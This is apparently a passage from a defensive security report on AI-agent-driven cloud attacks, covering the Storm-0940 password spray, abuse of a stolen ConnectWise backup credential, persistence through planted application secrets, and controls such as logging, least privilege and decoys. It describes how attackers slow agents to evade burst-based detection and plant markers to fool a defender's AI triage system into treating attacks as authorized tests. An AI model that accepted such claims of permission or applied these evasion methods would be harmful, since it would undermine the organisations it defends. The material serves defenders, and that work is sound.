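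Some of that time passes before a human sees anything. If audit entries take five minutes to reach the log system and a rule runs every ten minutes, the alert appears between five and 15 minutes after the event. The theft from Azure Key Vault took five minutes.

### False alarms and lost logs

Authorized tests produce the same bursts as attacks, just as they leave the same text in web logs. *User agent associated with penetration testing tool observed*, a rule guide from the monitoring company Datadog, lets analysts suppress future alerts for a tool's identity or address once they have confirmed that their own organization ran it. This keeps the alerts readable, but anyone who takes control of the exempted scanner also gets the exemption. An exception is safer if it covers only one address and one type of test, and expires the day the test ends.

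More of the traffic from AI agents is likely to be legitimate in future. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested their own multi-agent system, six existing agents and ten human professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. A monitoring system that hadn't been set up to allow for the study could have flagged the agents' probing as an attack. Companies also use AI agents for everyday work. AWS argues that fixed rules designed around human activity can't keep up with such agents. It recommends keeping a baseline of each agent's normal activity that adapts over time, and sells a product that does this. But if a baseline adapts too readily, an intruder could avoid detection by increasing activity slowly.

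Attackers have begun to exploit the resemblance between authorized tests and real attacks. According to Fastly's summary of the Cloud Security Alliance briefing, operators plant markers to persuade a defender's AI system that their activity is an authorized test. An AI that sorts alerts should therefore check them against the organization's own schedule of tests, and treat any claim of permission in the traffic as evidence to investigate.

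The briefing also warned that logging and other defensive tools can slow down or fail under the volume these attacks produce. Suppose a log collector accepts 5,000 events a second and discards the rest. A burst of web requests could fill that quota, even if the attackers didn't plan it, and the collector could discard the one entry showing a new administrator. A company can reduce the risk by sending its cloud audit logs and process logs through a separate channel from its web traffic logs, and by generating a test burst to check which entries arrive. Fastly, which sells services that absorb heavy traffic, also advises testing controls under load before an attack.

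### If the agents slow down

The NCSC and Google both expect later tools to be stealthier. Google also predicted in mid-November that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks would emerge within three to six months, or by about mid-May 2027. But the first step towards stealth requires no advance in AI, because a programmer can make an agent wait between actions with a line or two of code.

An operator who slows these frameworks down loses speed against each victim but keeps most of the scale. If the agent in the AWS decoy had waited ten minutes between actions, its 94 actions would have taken about 15 and a half hours. An operator running 1,000 such intrusions at once would still carry out 100 actions a minute overall, while no single victim would see more than six an hour. A spy who wants to stay for months has more reason to accept that delay than a thief does.

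Rules that rely on bursts would then catch much less, and a 15-minute window for combinations of actions would be far too short. Stretching the window to several days would catch more slow attacks but also flag more harmless activity, because most administrators list some resources and create others in a normal week. Rules that look for a single suspicious action would be less affected. A web server starting netcat is suspicious however slow the attack is, and so is an application making itself Global Administrator. A small security team that can write only a few rules should probably start with these.

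## Protecting cloud accounts and application credentials

By the time an application makes itself Global Administrator, an attacker probably controls it already. To stop the attack sooner, defenders need to protect the credentials that people and programs use to sign in. In October 2026, Storm-0940 went after both kinds of credentials within a week. Its password spray failed, but it got into customers' tenants with application credentials stolen from ConnectWise.

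### What account lockout left the attackers

The password spray targeted 327 accounts at eight organizations from 10 to 14 October. According to Tom's Hardware, it peaked on 11 October, when Microsoft recorded more than 111,000 failed logins, at up to 2,900 a minute. The agents can't have kept up that pace for long, because it would have produced the whole day's failures in about 38 minutes.

The whole spray made more than 151,000 attempts, an average of about 460 per account, and 48 accounts had more than 1,000 failures each. That is a lot for a spray, which is meant to try so few passwords on each account that none of them lock. By default, Microsoft's cloud locks an account after ten failed attempts, for a minute at first and longer if the failures continue. During a lockout it rejects even the correct password, so guesses made then are wasted.

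Almost 98% of the attempts ran into lockouts. The rest, a little over 3,000 guesses, averaged between nine and ten per account over five days. That is enough to find a very common password, so lockout alone doesn't explain why every guess failed. The passwords must also have been better than the first few on the attackers' list, or a second check must have stopped anyone who guessed correctly. Multifactor authentication adds that check by requiring something besides the password, such as a code from a phone.

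A patient attacker would have done nearly as well and been much harder to notice. One guess per account per day never triggers a ten-attempt lockout and still gives five guesses in five days. The October spray made about 90 times as many attempts for less than twice as many useful guesses. Storm-0940 has had access to quieter methods, since Microsoft called the sprays that supplied it with passwords from 2023 onwards "highly evasive". Although the October spray failed, the next one may be less obvious.

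The clean result is also weaker evidence of good defences than it seems. *Azure CLI Password Spray Hits at Least 78 Microsoft Accounts* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers in a separate campaign made more than 81 million login attempts between 12 and 26 June and got into at least 78 Microsoft accounts at 64 organizations, or roughly one success per million attempts. At that rate, 151,000 attempts would produce about 0.15 successes, so eight organizations no better protected than the June victims would probably have had no accounts breached in October either. The comparison is rough because the two campaigns tried different accounts and passwords.

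The June attackers succeeded partly by using an old sign-in method in which a program passes a username and password straight to Microsoft. No login page appears, so nothing prompts the user for a second factor. SC Media's *Password spraying attacks surge 155x, exploiting legacy authentication flaws* (2026) explains that many of the victims had multifactor authentication, but their policies didn't require it for this method. Eight of the 23 businesses in the article had no multifactor authentication. An administrator can close the same gap by listing every sign-in method the tenant accepts, blocking the obsolete ones and confirming that the multifactor policy covers every user on the rest.

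### How an application signs in without a person

ConnectWise sells mainly to managed service providers, the outside firms that run IT for smaller companies. Its Cloud Backup product, formerly SkyKick, copies their clients' email, files and Teams chats so that someone can restore them after an accident or a ransomware attack. Backups have to run at night and on weekends, so the software can't wait for an employee to log in. It works like this:

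1. ConnectWise registers the application once and holds its credential, which is a secret string or a certificate.
2. An administrator at each customer approves the permissions the application asks for. This creates an application identity in the customer's tenant.
3. When a backup is due, the software sends Microsoft its credential and the name of the customer's tenant.
4. Microsoft checks the credential and returns an access token, a temporary pass carrying the permissions that the customer approved.
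5. The software presents the token to Microsoft Graph and reads or changes the customer's data.

Anyone who steals the credential can start at step three. Huntress pointed out in iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) that the same credential works in every tenant that has approved the application. One theft from the vendor therefore affected the customers of many service providers.

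Multifactor authentication for users didn't help because no user took part. Justin Kohler of the security company SpecterOps explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services* that the credential belongs to the application, so there is no person or device to prompt. A customer could therefore have been exposed even if every employee had a hardware security key.

Alarms for failed logons didn't help either, because they count wrong passwords, and this credential worked the first time in any tenant that had approved the application. The successful sign-in was also recorded in a log of application sign-ins, which is separate from the user log that administrators see by default.

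The attackers didn't need much speed. Microsoft counted more than 200 application sign-ins in under four minutes, or a little over 50 a minute, which is less than 2% of the spray's peak rate.

By late October, ConnectWise had not established how the attackers got the credentials or whether a flaw in one of its products contributed. Attackers often find credentials left in public code, but nobody has reported that happening here. Either way, a customer's own password rules could not have prevented a theft from ConnectWise.

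### What Huntress found in customers' tenants

Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) gives the fullest account of the attack. On 15 October, between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC, somebody signed in as the backup application from an IP address at a commercial hosting company. Huntress monitors many small and mid-sized companies, so it could compare events across tenants. It confirmed unauthorized access to 162 tenants.

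On 13 and 14 October, somebody using the same address had tried and failed to guess passwords at four law firms. A team that noted the address then could have searched the application log for it the next day. The failed guesses were a warning, but a team with many failed logins to review might reasonably have closed the case because no password had worked.

Huntress later reported almost 1,000 tenants with sign-in activity from that address, including more than 300 with successful sign-ins, according to ITPro's *ConnectWise breach*. Help Net Security repeats these figures but traces the activity to Microsoft's internal cloud network, and adds that Huntress had not established that the same operator was behind both sets of sign-ins. 162 is the more reliable number until the conflict between these accounts is resolved.

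The clearest hostile act came hours before the main sweep. In one tenant, the intruder had a different ConnectWise application, which manages Teams, grant itself the Global Administrator role. Within about five minutes, the intruder had used it to add credentials to two other trusted applications, an IT management tool and Huntress's own security product. These credentials were valid until 2028 and would have kept working after ConnectWise shut down its applications. An investigator looking only at ConnectWise's products would have missed them. Huntress found and removed the one in its own application. ITPro quotes Huntress describing two tenants where the intruder followed this procedure, with some differences in where the credentials were added.

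The method fits what Microsoft knows of the group. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that Storm-0940 usually keeps its access to cloud systems by adding credentials to existing applications.

Huntress also found that ConnectWise applications in roughly 50 organizations had given themselves administrator roles, mostly over Exchange, Microsoft's email system. This looked hostile but was probably ConnectWise's own automation, because the software signature matched. ConnectWise hadn't confirmed this, but if that explanation is right, an alert for every application that gives itself any administrator role would have produced about 50 false alarms during a real incident.

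On the same day, someone used the hosting address to try the credential on 16 organizations working on policy, national security, trade and critical minerals. These are more plausible targets for an intelligence service than a random set of small businesses. Most of them didn't use ConnectWise and had never approved the application, so it had no identity in their tenants and the sign-ins failed.

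Nobody has published a reliable account of what the attackers took. Huntress examined one tenant in detail and saw no sign that anyone had opened email or files, but it cautioned that Microsoft doesn't log some of the ways applications read data. A lack of log entries is therefore weak evidence that the data is safe.

### Figures that reports mix up

Many reports merge the spray, the ConnectWise sign-ins and the group's other intrusions into one attack.

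| Figure | What it measures | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 2,900 a minute | Failed password guesses at the spray's peak | Giving it as the speed of the ConnectWise sign-ins |
| More than 151,000 | Failed password guesses in the whole spray | Counting them as failed ConnectWise sign-ins |
| More than 2,250 | Tenants where the attackers tried ConnectWise credentials | Counting them as breaches |
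| More than 300 | Tenants where Huntress saw successful sign-ins | Assuming that each one lost data |
| Under three hours | Time to privileged access in several intrusions in the wider campaign | Giving it as the time needed in ConnectWise customers' tenants |

The confusion over speed seems to have started with Microsoft. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes a sentence from the company's post that mentions the 2,250 tenants and the 2,900 attempts a minute together. Later in the post, Microsoft attributes that rate to the spray on 11 October, four days before the sweep that Huntress saw. Business Today's *AI Powered hackers, 2,900 attempts a minute* wrongly attributed both the spray's speed and its 151,000 failures to the ConnectWise sign-ins. The sweep Huntress saw lasted more than two hours, but at 2,900 attempts a minute the attackers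 could have tried all 2,250 tenants in 47 seconds.

Most of the ConnectWise attempts failed, as Computer Crime Research Center reports, but the successful ones used a valid credential. A limit on failed logons would not have stopped them because they didn't depend on repeated wrong guesses. The merged version describes many failures, which could lead a defender to conclude that such a limit would have worked.

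At least one news report has also overstated the 2,250 figure. The Vanguard USA's summary of the FBI's warning said the compromise "gave access" to that many tenants. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) describes the same figure as attempted sign-ins, and Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide* adds that Microsoft itself had clarified this. Microsoft hasn't said how many tenants the attackers entered.

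IBTimes UK links the three hours to privileged access in the group's wider campaign and treats the ConnectWise abuse separately. An attacker with the backup credential needed far less time, because the first token already gave access to a customer's mail and files.

It is also unclear whether the hackers used ARTEX in the original theft. CNA reports that they used it to compromise ConnectWise, but Microsoft, as quoted, describes the group using it to attack the customers after gaining access.

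### Saving the logs while shutting the attackers out

ConnectWise disabled seven of its application identities on 17 October, revoked their certificates and cancelled the shared backup credentials. It shut off the backup application at 05:00 UTC, nearly 47 hours after the main sweep began. Tokens already issued could still work until they expired, which by default usually takes 60 to 90 minutes. The shutdown also didn't undo the attackers' changes inside customers' tenants. ConnectWise can't see into those tenants, so each customer, or its service provider, had to look for the changes.

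According to Soha's report, the FBI advises saving evidence before revoking access, but without delaying urgent containment. These two aims can conflict. Saving evidence first matters because clean-up can destroy the record of what happened. If an administrator deletes an unfamiliar secret without noting when it appeared and which identity added it, the team may never find out what else that identity changed.

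Huntress advises disabling the ConnectWise applications rather than deleting them, which avoids most of the conflict between stopping an intruder and preserving evidence. A disabled application can't obtain new tokens, but its permissions, owners and credentials stay in the directory for investigators to examine. An administrator can disable an application in a minute or two while a colleague starts copying the logs. If only one person is on duty and an intruder is changing accounts, that person should disable the application first.

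Legal 500 lists the records that the FBI wants organizations to keep:

- Sign-in records from Entra, Microsoft's identity system, which include the identity used and the address it came from.
- Entra audit records, which cover changes to accounts, roles and credentials.
- Records from Purview Audit, which covers activity in services such as email and file storage.
- Data from the organization's central log system, if it has one.
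- Microsoft Graph activity, if the organization had already turned on that log.

The FBI's starting date for ConnectWise searches is 1 October, while ConnectWise's instructions set 13 October as the minimum and suggested 1 October only as a possibility. The earlier date is safer. Microsoft traces the campaign to as early as September, so a team with older records should search those as well.

Many organizations won't have these logs, because Entra normally keeps sign-in and audit records for only 30 days on its paid plans and seven days on the free one. A company that first acted on the FBI's warning of 13 November would have had records back to 14 October on a paid plan, one day before the main sweep, and nothing from October on the free plan. Purview's standard setting keeps records for 180 days, so some of the directory changes may still be there after Entra has deleted its copy. Exporting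 the logs every day to separate storage would avoid the problem in future.

### Removing what the attackers added

Once the logs are safe, the team can start the clean-up. The order of the steps matters because an intruder who still has administrator access can replace a secret as fast as the team removes it.

1. Confirm that the affected applications are disabled, and remove any administrator role that an attacker gave to an application or a person.
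2. List the credentials on every application in the tenant, including those that have nothing to do with ConnectWise. Huntress advised checking for any added since 13 October; a team that has records from 1 October can start there.
3. Match each new credential with the audit entry that shows which identity added it, and ask the application's owner or vendor whether they expected it.
4. Remove the credentials that nobody can explain, then look up every sign-in and change made with them.
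5. Investigate any other identity that those changes touched, and repeat until no new ones turn up.

A hypothetical example from an accounting firm shows why the last step is necessary. On 15 October, a ConnectWise application added a secret to the firm's payroll program. The payroll vendor says that it replaces its secrets only in March, so the administrator deletes the new one. The administrator then finds in the sign-in log that someone used the secret on 16 October, and in the audit log that the payroll program created a guest account an hour later. If the administrator had stopped after deleting the secret, the guest account would still work.

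Attackers can leave other ways back in. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, ConnectWise told customers to check who owns each application, what permissions people have approved and which security policies have changed recently. They should also check federation trusts, which are agreements to accept sign-ins that another system has verified. Mailboxes should be checked for forwarding rules and delegated access, because a rule that copies the finance director's mail to an outside address keeps working without anyone signing in.

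Some affected companies may not know this applies to them, because a small firm might have bought the backup through a reseller and never have heard of ConnectWise or SkyKick. ConnectWise asked its partners to pass the instructions on to whoever administers each tenant, including tenants with dormant SkyKick connections. A company that stopped using the product years ago may still have the product's identity in its directory, with all the old permissions.

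### Limiting what a stolen credential can do

The best reason to remove unused applications is what happened to the 16 organizations in the second wave. A review starts by listing every application identity in the tenant, with its permissions, last sign-in and owner within the organization. Any application with no owner and no recent sign-in is a candidate for removal. Disabling it for a month first will show whether a yearly job depends on it.

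Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies’ secrets at risk* reports that the attackers used permissions including Directory.ReadWrite.All, which lets an application change much of the directory. RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory and Application.ReadWrite.All are even more dangerous. The first lets an application assign administrator roles, including to itself, and the second lets it add credentials to other applications. An application with either of these two permissions needs the same protection as a human administrator.

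There is some evidence that tighter permissions can block one way for attackers to stay in a tenant, though this may not end the intrusion. Microsoft (2026) described an intrusion in which another group, Storm-2949, tried to keep its access by adding credentials to an application identity. The attempt failed because the attackers lacked the necessary permissions, but they kept exploring, took over three more user accounts by tricking people, and stole files from cloud storage.

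The FBI recommends giving applications that serve many customers only the permissions they need. A backup product still needs broad permissions, because it has to read everything it copies and write whatever it restores. Customers have little room to negotiate, because the vendor decides which permissions the product requests. Vendors could use a read-only identity for nightly backups and a separate identity with write access that stays disabled until somebody needs to restore something. A thief who stole the read-only credential could still read the mail but couldn't change anything.

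Conditional access rules allow or block a sign-in depending on its circumstances, such as the address it comes from. Rules written for users don't apply to applications. Microsoft offers separate rules for application identities, but it has limited them to applications that an organization registers in its own tenant. Unless Microsoft has since extended them, a ConnectWise customer could not have used them to block the credential stolen in the October sweep, even though Huntress noted that the real backup application signs in from Microsoft's own cloud network and the attackers came from a commercial host. Application rules are still worth setting up for in-house programs, such as a script that should only ever connect from one server.

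For a vendor's application, the practical substitute is an alert. A team can record the networks each powerful application normally signs in from, and investigate the first sign-in from anywhere else. One unusual sign-in is enough to trigger the alert, so it could have worked in a tenant where the attackers signed in only once. An attacker who rents a machine in Microsoft's cloud might avoid the alert if the rule accepts every address in that cloud.

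New application credentials need their own alert. People add them fairly rarely, and Entra records each addition in its audit log. The most suspicious case is one application adding a credential to another, as happened with the secrets valid until 2028. New administrator roles also deserve an alert, but a team should first find out what its existing applications do routinely, as the Exchange roles in those 50 or so organizations show. It can then exempt one particular application for one particular role, and still receive an alert if the same application makes itself Global Administrator.

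Administrators can also limit how long new secrets last. With a 90-day limit, a secret planted in October 2026 would expire by the end of January 2027 even if nobody found it. An intruder who has become Global Administrator can remove the limit first, but that adds another entry to the audit log, which could trigger an alert.

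## Reducing what automated attackers can reach

Tight permissions limit what an attacker can do with a stolen credential, but the attacker first has to find that credential or a server to break into. An organization's "attack surface" is everything an outsider can reach and try to exploit. It includes a company's main website, a supplier portal that nobody has updated in years and a password an employee saved in public code. Defenders were trying to shrink their attack surfaces long before ARTEX, but they could often leave the tedious parts until last because attackers tended to do the same.

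### Why neglected systems are now worth attacking

Suppose a company has 200 forgotten web addresses, and one of them leads to something valuable. A person who spends two hours on each would need 400 hours to check them all, and would probably pick another victim. Twenty agents that spend ten minutes on each would finish in an hour and 40 minutes. The agents can be less skilled than the person, because the operator can run them again if they miss something.

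Irregular's *Offense at Scale* describes this as AI making the hardest parts of an attack easy enough to apply broadly. A model can have this effect by doing only the tedious searching, with a human taking over when it finds something.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the FBI considers ARTEX particularly effective against systems that get less security attention than a company's flagship applications. Its examples are partner and supplier portals, mobile backends, employee and sales-support tools, legacy services and connections to other companies' software. A mobile backend is the server a phone app connects to. Developers sometimes put a security check in the app and forget to repeat it on the server, so an attacker can bypass the check by sending requests to the server directly.

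The security chiefs at the Cloud Security Alliance's emergency session described similar entry points. According to Fastly, attackers had entered through forgotten systems, systems inherited from acquired companies, sign-up and password-reset pages, keys leaked in public code and flaws in other companies' software. The FBI also warned that ARTEX can map which organizations trust one another and enter through the weakest. Attackers may therefore target a small supplier that has nothing worth stealing in order to reach its customers.

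Attackers also find new systems quickly. AWS put decoy AI systems online and measured how long it took for someone to try an AI exploit on them. Infobae reports that the median fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, when the fastest contact came after 87 seconds. If a team puts such a server online and waits 107 minutes to set the administrator password, the odds of an attempt in that time are roughly even.

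These figures cover attempts by all attackers, whether or not they used ARTEX and whether or not they succeeded. They also can't be used to estimate how quickly agents find an old supplier portal, because AI systems became an unusually popular target in 2026. Attempts to exploit known flaws in AI systems rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter to 6.2 million in the third, while attempts against the other technologies AWS monitors rose by about 80%.

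A campaign against AI applications that began on 3 October is more directly linked to ARTEX. Amazon concluded with moderate confidence that the attackers used the framework. Their methods included exploiting default administrator passwords, unfinished installations and exposed configuration files, according to Columbus Post. Amazon told organizations to assume that attackers will quickly find exposed secrets and configuration mistakes, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*.

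### What each control takes away from the agent

The table lists the main controls and the bodies that recommend each one, based on published summaries of their advice. A missing name doesn't imply disagreement, since these are only summaries and CISA repeats most of what the other agencies had already advised.

| Control | What the agent loses | Bodies that advise it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and withdrawal of services | Systems to attack | Microsoft, FBI, UK NCSC, CISA |
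| Patching | Known flaws | Microsoft, UK NCSC, CISA |
| Limits on requests | Fast, repeated attempts | Microsoft, UK NCSC |
| Limits on sign-ups | A supply of new accounts | UK NCSC, Irish NCSC |
| Bot detection or challenges | Easy automated access | UK NCSC, Irish NCSC |
| Uninformative error messages | Clues for the next attempt | UK NCSC |
| Restricted outbound connections | Downloaded tools and a way to send data out | Microsoft |
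| Least privilege | Extra powers from each stolen account | UK NCSC, CISA |
| Segmentation | Routes to other machines | CISA |
| Penetration tests | Weaknesses the owner hasn't noticed | Swiss NCSC, UK NCSC |

**Inventory and withdrawal.** A company can't remove a server it has forgotten. Domain records list the company's web addresses, cloud bills show the machines it still pays for, and public logs of website certificates, which attackers can also read, often contain names the IT department no longer recognizes. Each system found this way then needs an owner who can explain what it is for.

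Britain's NCSC recommends closing as many services as possible to everyone except staff and partners, then hardening the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The FBI also advises restricting sensitive administrative services to trusted networks (Legal 500). Many public websites sit behind a filtering service, and Fastly advises checking whether the server itself still accepts direct connections. If it does, an agent that finds its address can bypass the filter.

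**Patching.** CISA lists patch management among its main controls. The NCSC also wants organizations to fix vulnerabilities, but it found that the frameworks mostly exploit basic failings, including weak APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data). Patching doesn't fix these failings, and an attacker can still log in to a fully patched server that has a default password.

Old flaws still matter. Amazon's findings on the October campaign refer to a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, that lets an outsider run code without logging in. Langflow version 1.3.0 fixed it, and in May 2025, about 17 months before the campaign, CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers exploit. If a fix isn't ready, a web firewall can block requests that match the attack. Fastly advises giving each temporary firewall rule an owner and a review date, so that nobody mistakes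 it for a fix.

**Limits on requests and sign-ups.** These two controls depend on each other. A supplier portal might show invoice 1001 at an address ending in "1001" without checking whether the invoice belongs to the person asking. An agent with one account could then copy all 10,000 invoices by changing the number. At 60 requests a minute, that takes just under three hours. A limit of five a minute per account raises it to more than 33 hours, which gives someone a chance to notice. But if the agent can open 20 accounts, the time falls to 100 minutes.

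The NCSC therefore recommends applying limits to accounts, API tokens and logged-in sessions, and slowing account creation, especially with disposable email addresses. Limits by IP address alone would be weaker, since attackers can change addresses. These measures don't fix the portal itself, which should prevent suppliers from seeing each other's invoices.

**Bot challenges.** A challenge makes a visitor prove that it is a person, or at least a normal browser. This may stop a simple script, but Infosecurity Magazine notes that ARTEX has tools for attacks through a web browser, so a test that only checks for a browser might not stop it. Challenges also block legitimate programs, such as a customer's accounting software that collects invoices every night. The NCSC suggests challenges for high-priority systems, the Irish agency recommends bot detection, and Fastly warns against putting approved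 programs through blanket challenges.

**Uninformative error messages.** An error message that names the database product and a missing column can help an attacking agent choose which kind of attack to write next. "Something went wrong, reference 4821" reveals much less, and staff can use the reference to find the full error in the log. Password-reset pages need the same care, because "no account with that address" lets an agent work out which addresses do have accounts. Differences in reply codes and response times can still reveal information when the messages are vague.

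**Outbound connections.** Microsoft advises letting a web server contact only the destinations it needs. This makes it harder for an agent that gets in to download more tools or send data to its operator. The attackers in the CyberStrikeAI case bypassed such a block within minutes by using another machine as a relay, so the rules have to cover neighbouring machines too.

Some requests that never leave the cloud also need restricting. In the October campaign, Amazon saw attempts to make a victim's server send requests to the cloud's metadata service, which can give a machine temporary credentials. AWS customers can require a newer version of this service, IMDSv2, which makes the caller request a session token first. Many simple attacks of this kind can't get a token, because the attacker controls only the address that the server fetches.

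**Least privilege and segmentation.** Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its job requires, and segmentation means dividing a network so that machines can reach only the ones they need. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* describes intrusions in which both would have helped. Attackers broke into web servers, searched the application files for database passwords and tried them on internal production databases. If a web server can reach only its own database, attackers can't use passwords for other databases from that server. If the server's database account can read product prices but not customer records, attackers can't use its password to read those records.

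Clever planning doesn't directly defeat segmentation. TrustedSec's *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode* notes that a machine with no route to another "does not acquire a route because someone wrote a better prompt." The article also describes real networks as a patchwork of old exceptions and half-finished deployments, with controls that block attacks in one department and only record them in another. An agent can keep going until it has tried every exception. Microsoft's instruction to run endpoint protection, the security software on individual machines, on every internet-facing server and "keep it blocking" partly addresses this problem.

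### Where to start

The advice differs most clearly on what to fix first. The Alliance's briefing tells companies to lock down the entry points of their three most critical applications within a week and to scan their code for exposed keys. The FBI's warning draws attention to systems that nobody considers critical. Microsoft recommends starting with whatever leads to sensitive data or powerful accounts, and mapping what an attacker could reach from each exposed system.

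Microsoft's approach reconciles the other two. A neglected supplier portal that can query the main customer database is an entry point to a critical application, even if it looks unimportant in the inventory, while an equally neglected site that holds only old press releases and connects to nothing can wait. Mapping these connections takes time, so a company that doesn't yet know them could start with the Alliance's one-week list.

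The Swiss agency recommends regular penetration tests of an organization's IT systems, while the NCSC suggests them "where appropriate". A small firm that can't afford frequent tests would probably gain more from closing services it knows it doesn't need than from paying for a test.

### From GitHub to Azure Key Vault in five minutes

Microsoft's five-minute case is a useful test of these controls because it is simple. An agent began searching GitHub for client secrets, which are passwords that applications use to sign in, and five minutes later it had taken data from Azure Key Vault. @IT reports only the start, the end and the time taken, so the steps in between are inferred from how Azure works.

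1. *Someone published a secret.* This could have happened months before the five minutes began. A scanner that checks code before it reaches GitHub can stop the upload, and the FBI advises scanning both repositories and the systems that build software from them. A program that runs in Azure can often use a managed identity instead, for which Azure handles the credentials, so a developer has no secret to leak.
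2. *The agent found it.* Revoking the secret first would have ended the attack. Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley, in *Securing non-human identities*, explain that Cloudflare automatically revokes its own tokens when GitHub reports one in a public repository. Companies that use other providers should check whether theirs does the same or only sends a warning. Deleting the file isn't enough, because the repository's history keeps the old version.
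3. *The agent signed in as the application.* It also needed the identifiers of the application and the tenant, which configuration files often list beside the secret. A short expiry date could have made the secret useless by then. For an application that the company had registered itself, a conditional access rule could have refused a sign-in from an unfamiliar address.
4. *It opened the vault.* The application must have had permission to read something there. An application that only sends email needs no such permission, and one that needs a single database password can have a vault of its own. The vault also has a firewall, which can refuse connections from outside the company's network even if the caller has a valid token.
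5. *It copied the data.* No exposure control helps much after this. If the company had turned on the vault's access log, it could at least see which secrets the agent had read and replace them.

Effective controls at any of the first four steps could have stopped the attack, and most of them work without anyone reacting while it is under way. The company had only minutes to answer an alert, whereas it may have had months to revoke the secret. Many other organizations have probably left secrets exposed too. The security company GitGuardian counted more than 28 million secrets published in public GitHub repositories in one year, according to Hutchings and colleagues.

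### A token without limits at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's *Adapting to AI penetration testing orchestrators* (2026), published on the day of the FBI's warning, describes platforms like ARTEX as increasingly powerful tools for attacking exposed infrastructure. Columbus Post reports that in one incident Cloudflare investigated, attackers obtained an API token that worked across a whole customer account. The token was linked to a compromised build system, which automatically tests and publishes new code, and had no limits on where requests could come from or how many could be made.

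The attackers used it to send about 400 requests for database copies within an hour, though Cloudflare didn't confirm that any of them returned data. They also created small programs on Cloudflare's network, with names such as "artex-pgrecon-", and tried to keep their access.

Restricting the token to approved addresses would have blocked its use from any other machine. This might not have helped if the attackers sent their requests through the compromised build system, because that system's address would have been approved.

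A limit on requests would also have had to be set carefully. A general limit of 100 requests a minute might never have taken effect, because the overall activity exceeded 69 a minute and the dump requests averaged only one every nine seconds. A separate limit of five dumps a day would have blocked all but five of the 400, but an attacker may want only one complete copy.

Narrower permissions look like the better control here. A system that publishes code rarely needs to copy databases, so its token could omit that permission. But the system may well need to create programs on Cloudflare's network, and if so, the attackers could still have used the token to plant their own.

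### How much evidence supports the controls

Most of the advice on reducing exposure is based on long experience with human intruders. That experience is relevant because ARTEX uses the same techniques, but it doesn't show how well a control holds up against an attacker that retries constantly and costs little to run. No published study seems to compare similar organizations with and without these controls during ARTEX attacks.

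In the ConnectWise case, the stolen credential failed at most of the 16 policy and trade organizations where Storm-0940 tried it, because they had never approved the backup application. This is good direct evidence for removing unused integrations, although these organizations weren't customers and so had no integration to remove.

The evidence for the other controls is weaker. The relay in the CyberStrikeAI case suggests that restricting outbound connections delays attackers, at least if the restrictions have gaps. The victims' accounts from the Alliance's session show where attackers got in, which is a good reason to check those entry points, but they don't show how many similar companies closed them and escaped. The case for bot challenges and vague error messages is so far mostly that they ought to hinder an agent that works the way ARTEX does.

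A company can get better evidence about its own systems by testing them. The Alliance's briefing, as Fastly summarizes it, suggests that companies run a vetted framework like ARTEX against themselves in an isolated environment. A team could copy its supplier portal, run the agents against the copy ten times, apply one control and run them ten more times. If the agents reach the database eight times before the change and once afterwards, the control probably works against that configuration. A different AI model might do better, so the team should repeat the test when stronger models come out.

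### Roth's case for removing more

Florian Roth thinks organizations should go further than the official lists. Help Net Security reports that his approach, which he calls "defensive minimalism", would limit what attackers can reach to only the capabilities people need for their jobs. A company would need a reason to keep each port, plugin, feature, dependency, long-lived credential and vendor connection, and it would remove some services entirely.

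He argues that cheap agents can now examine every company closely, down to its code history and archived copies of its website. Faster detection won't make up for this, he says, because an alert may arrive in seconds but the decision to take a live system offline can still take an hour. No one has to make that decision about a service the company has already removed.

The second step, removal, is stronger because it works even if the defender can't recognize the attacker or the agent isn't noisy. The five-minute Key Vault theft supports this, since a company that had already removed an old secret would have had no theft of it to detect.

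But many exposed services exist because people use them. For example, a supplier portal might handle three orders a week from each of 40 suppliers. If the company shuts it down and staff have to spend ten minutes processing each order by email, that adds 20 hours of work a week. Email also brings risks, including forged invoices. Some employees may set up an unofficial replacement that the security team doesn't know about, which would leave the company with less control than before.

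In the ConnectWise case, shutting off Cloud Backup cut the attackers' route into customers' tenants, but it also took a backup service away from companies that might have needed it to recover from an attack. Roth's proposal partly allows for this by keeping offline backups among the basics that minimalism doesn't replace, along with phishing-resistant logins, faster patching and lists of approved software. A customer with a separate offline copy could have accepted the shutdown much more easily.

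His standard also leaves room for services that people need, but it can be hard to decide which those are. Usage logs help but can mislead, because a tax-reporting tool that three people open once a year may be essential, and a dashboard that loads automatically on 500 screens may be useless. The department that wants to keep a service could pay for its patching and monitoring, which would give it a reason to be honest about whether it needs the service.

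Removing part of a service is often easier than removing all of it. The company in the example could require a login for the portal that only its 40 suppliers have, and switch off the file upload page that two of them use. Those two could send their files another way, and an agent that got into the portal would have one fewer place to put a web shell.

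## Decoys, delays and false evidence

A decoy is an extra target that has no legitimate use and raises an alarm when attackers try it. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects decoys to work against ARTEX and similar frameworks. Because these frameworks currently prioritise speed over stealth, they "will likely interact with honeypots, tarpits and tripwires", as Help Net Security reports.

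Suppose a company's network has 50 real machines and five decoys. A careful intruder who connects to ten of the 55 at random has about a 65% chance of touching at least one decoy. For an agent that tries 30, the chance is more than 98%. Real intruders don't choose at random, and one who already knows which server holds the payroll can go straight there. ARTEX usually starts without that knowledge, so it has to try the machines it finds, and trying one more takes almost no extra effort.

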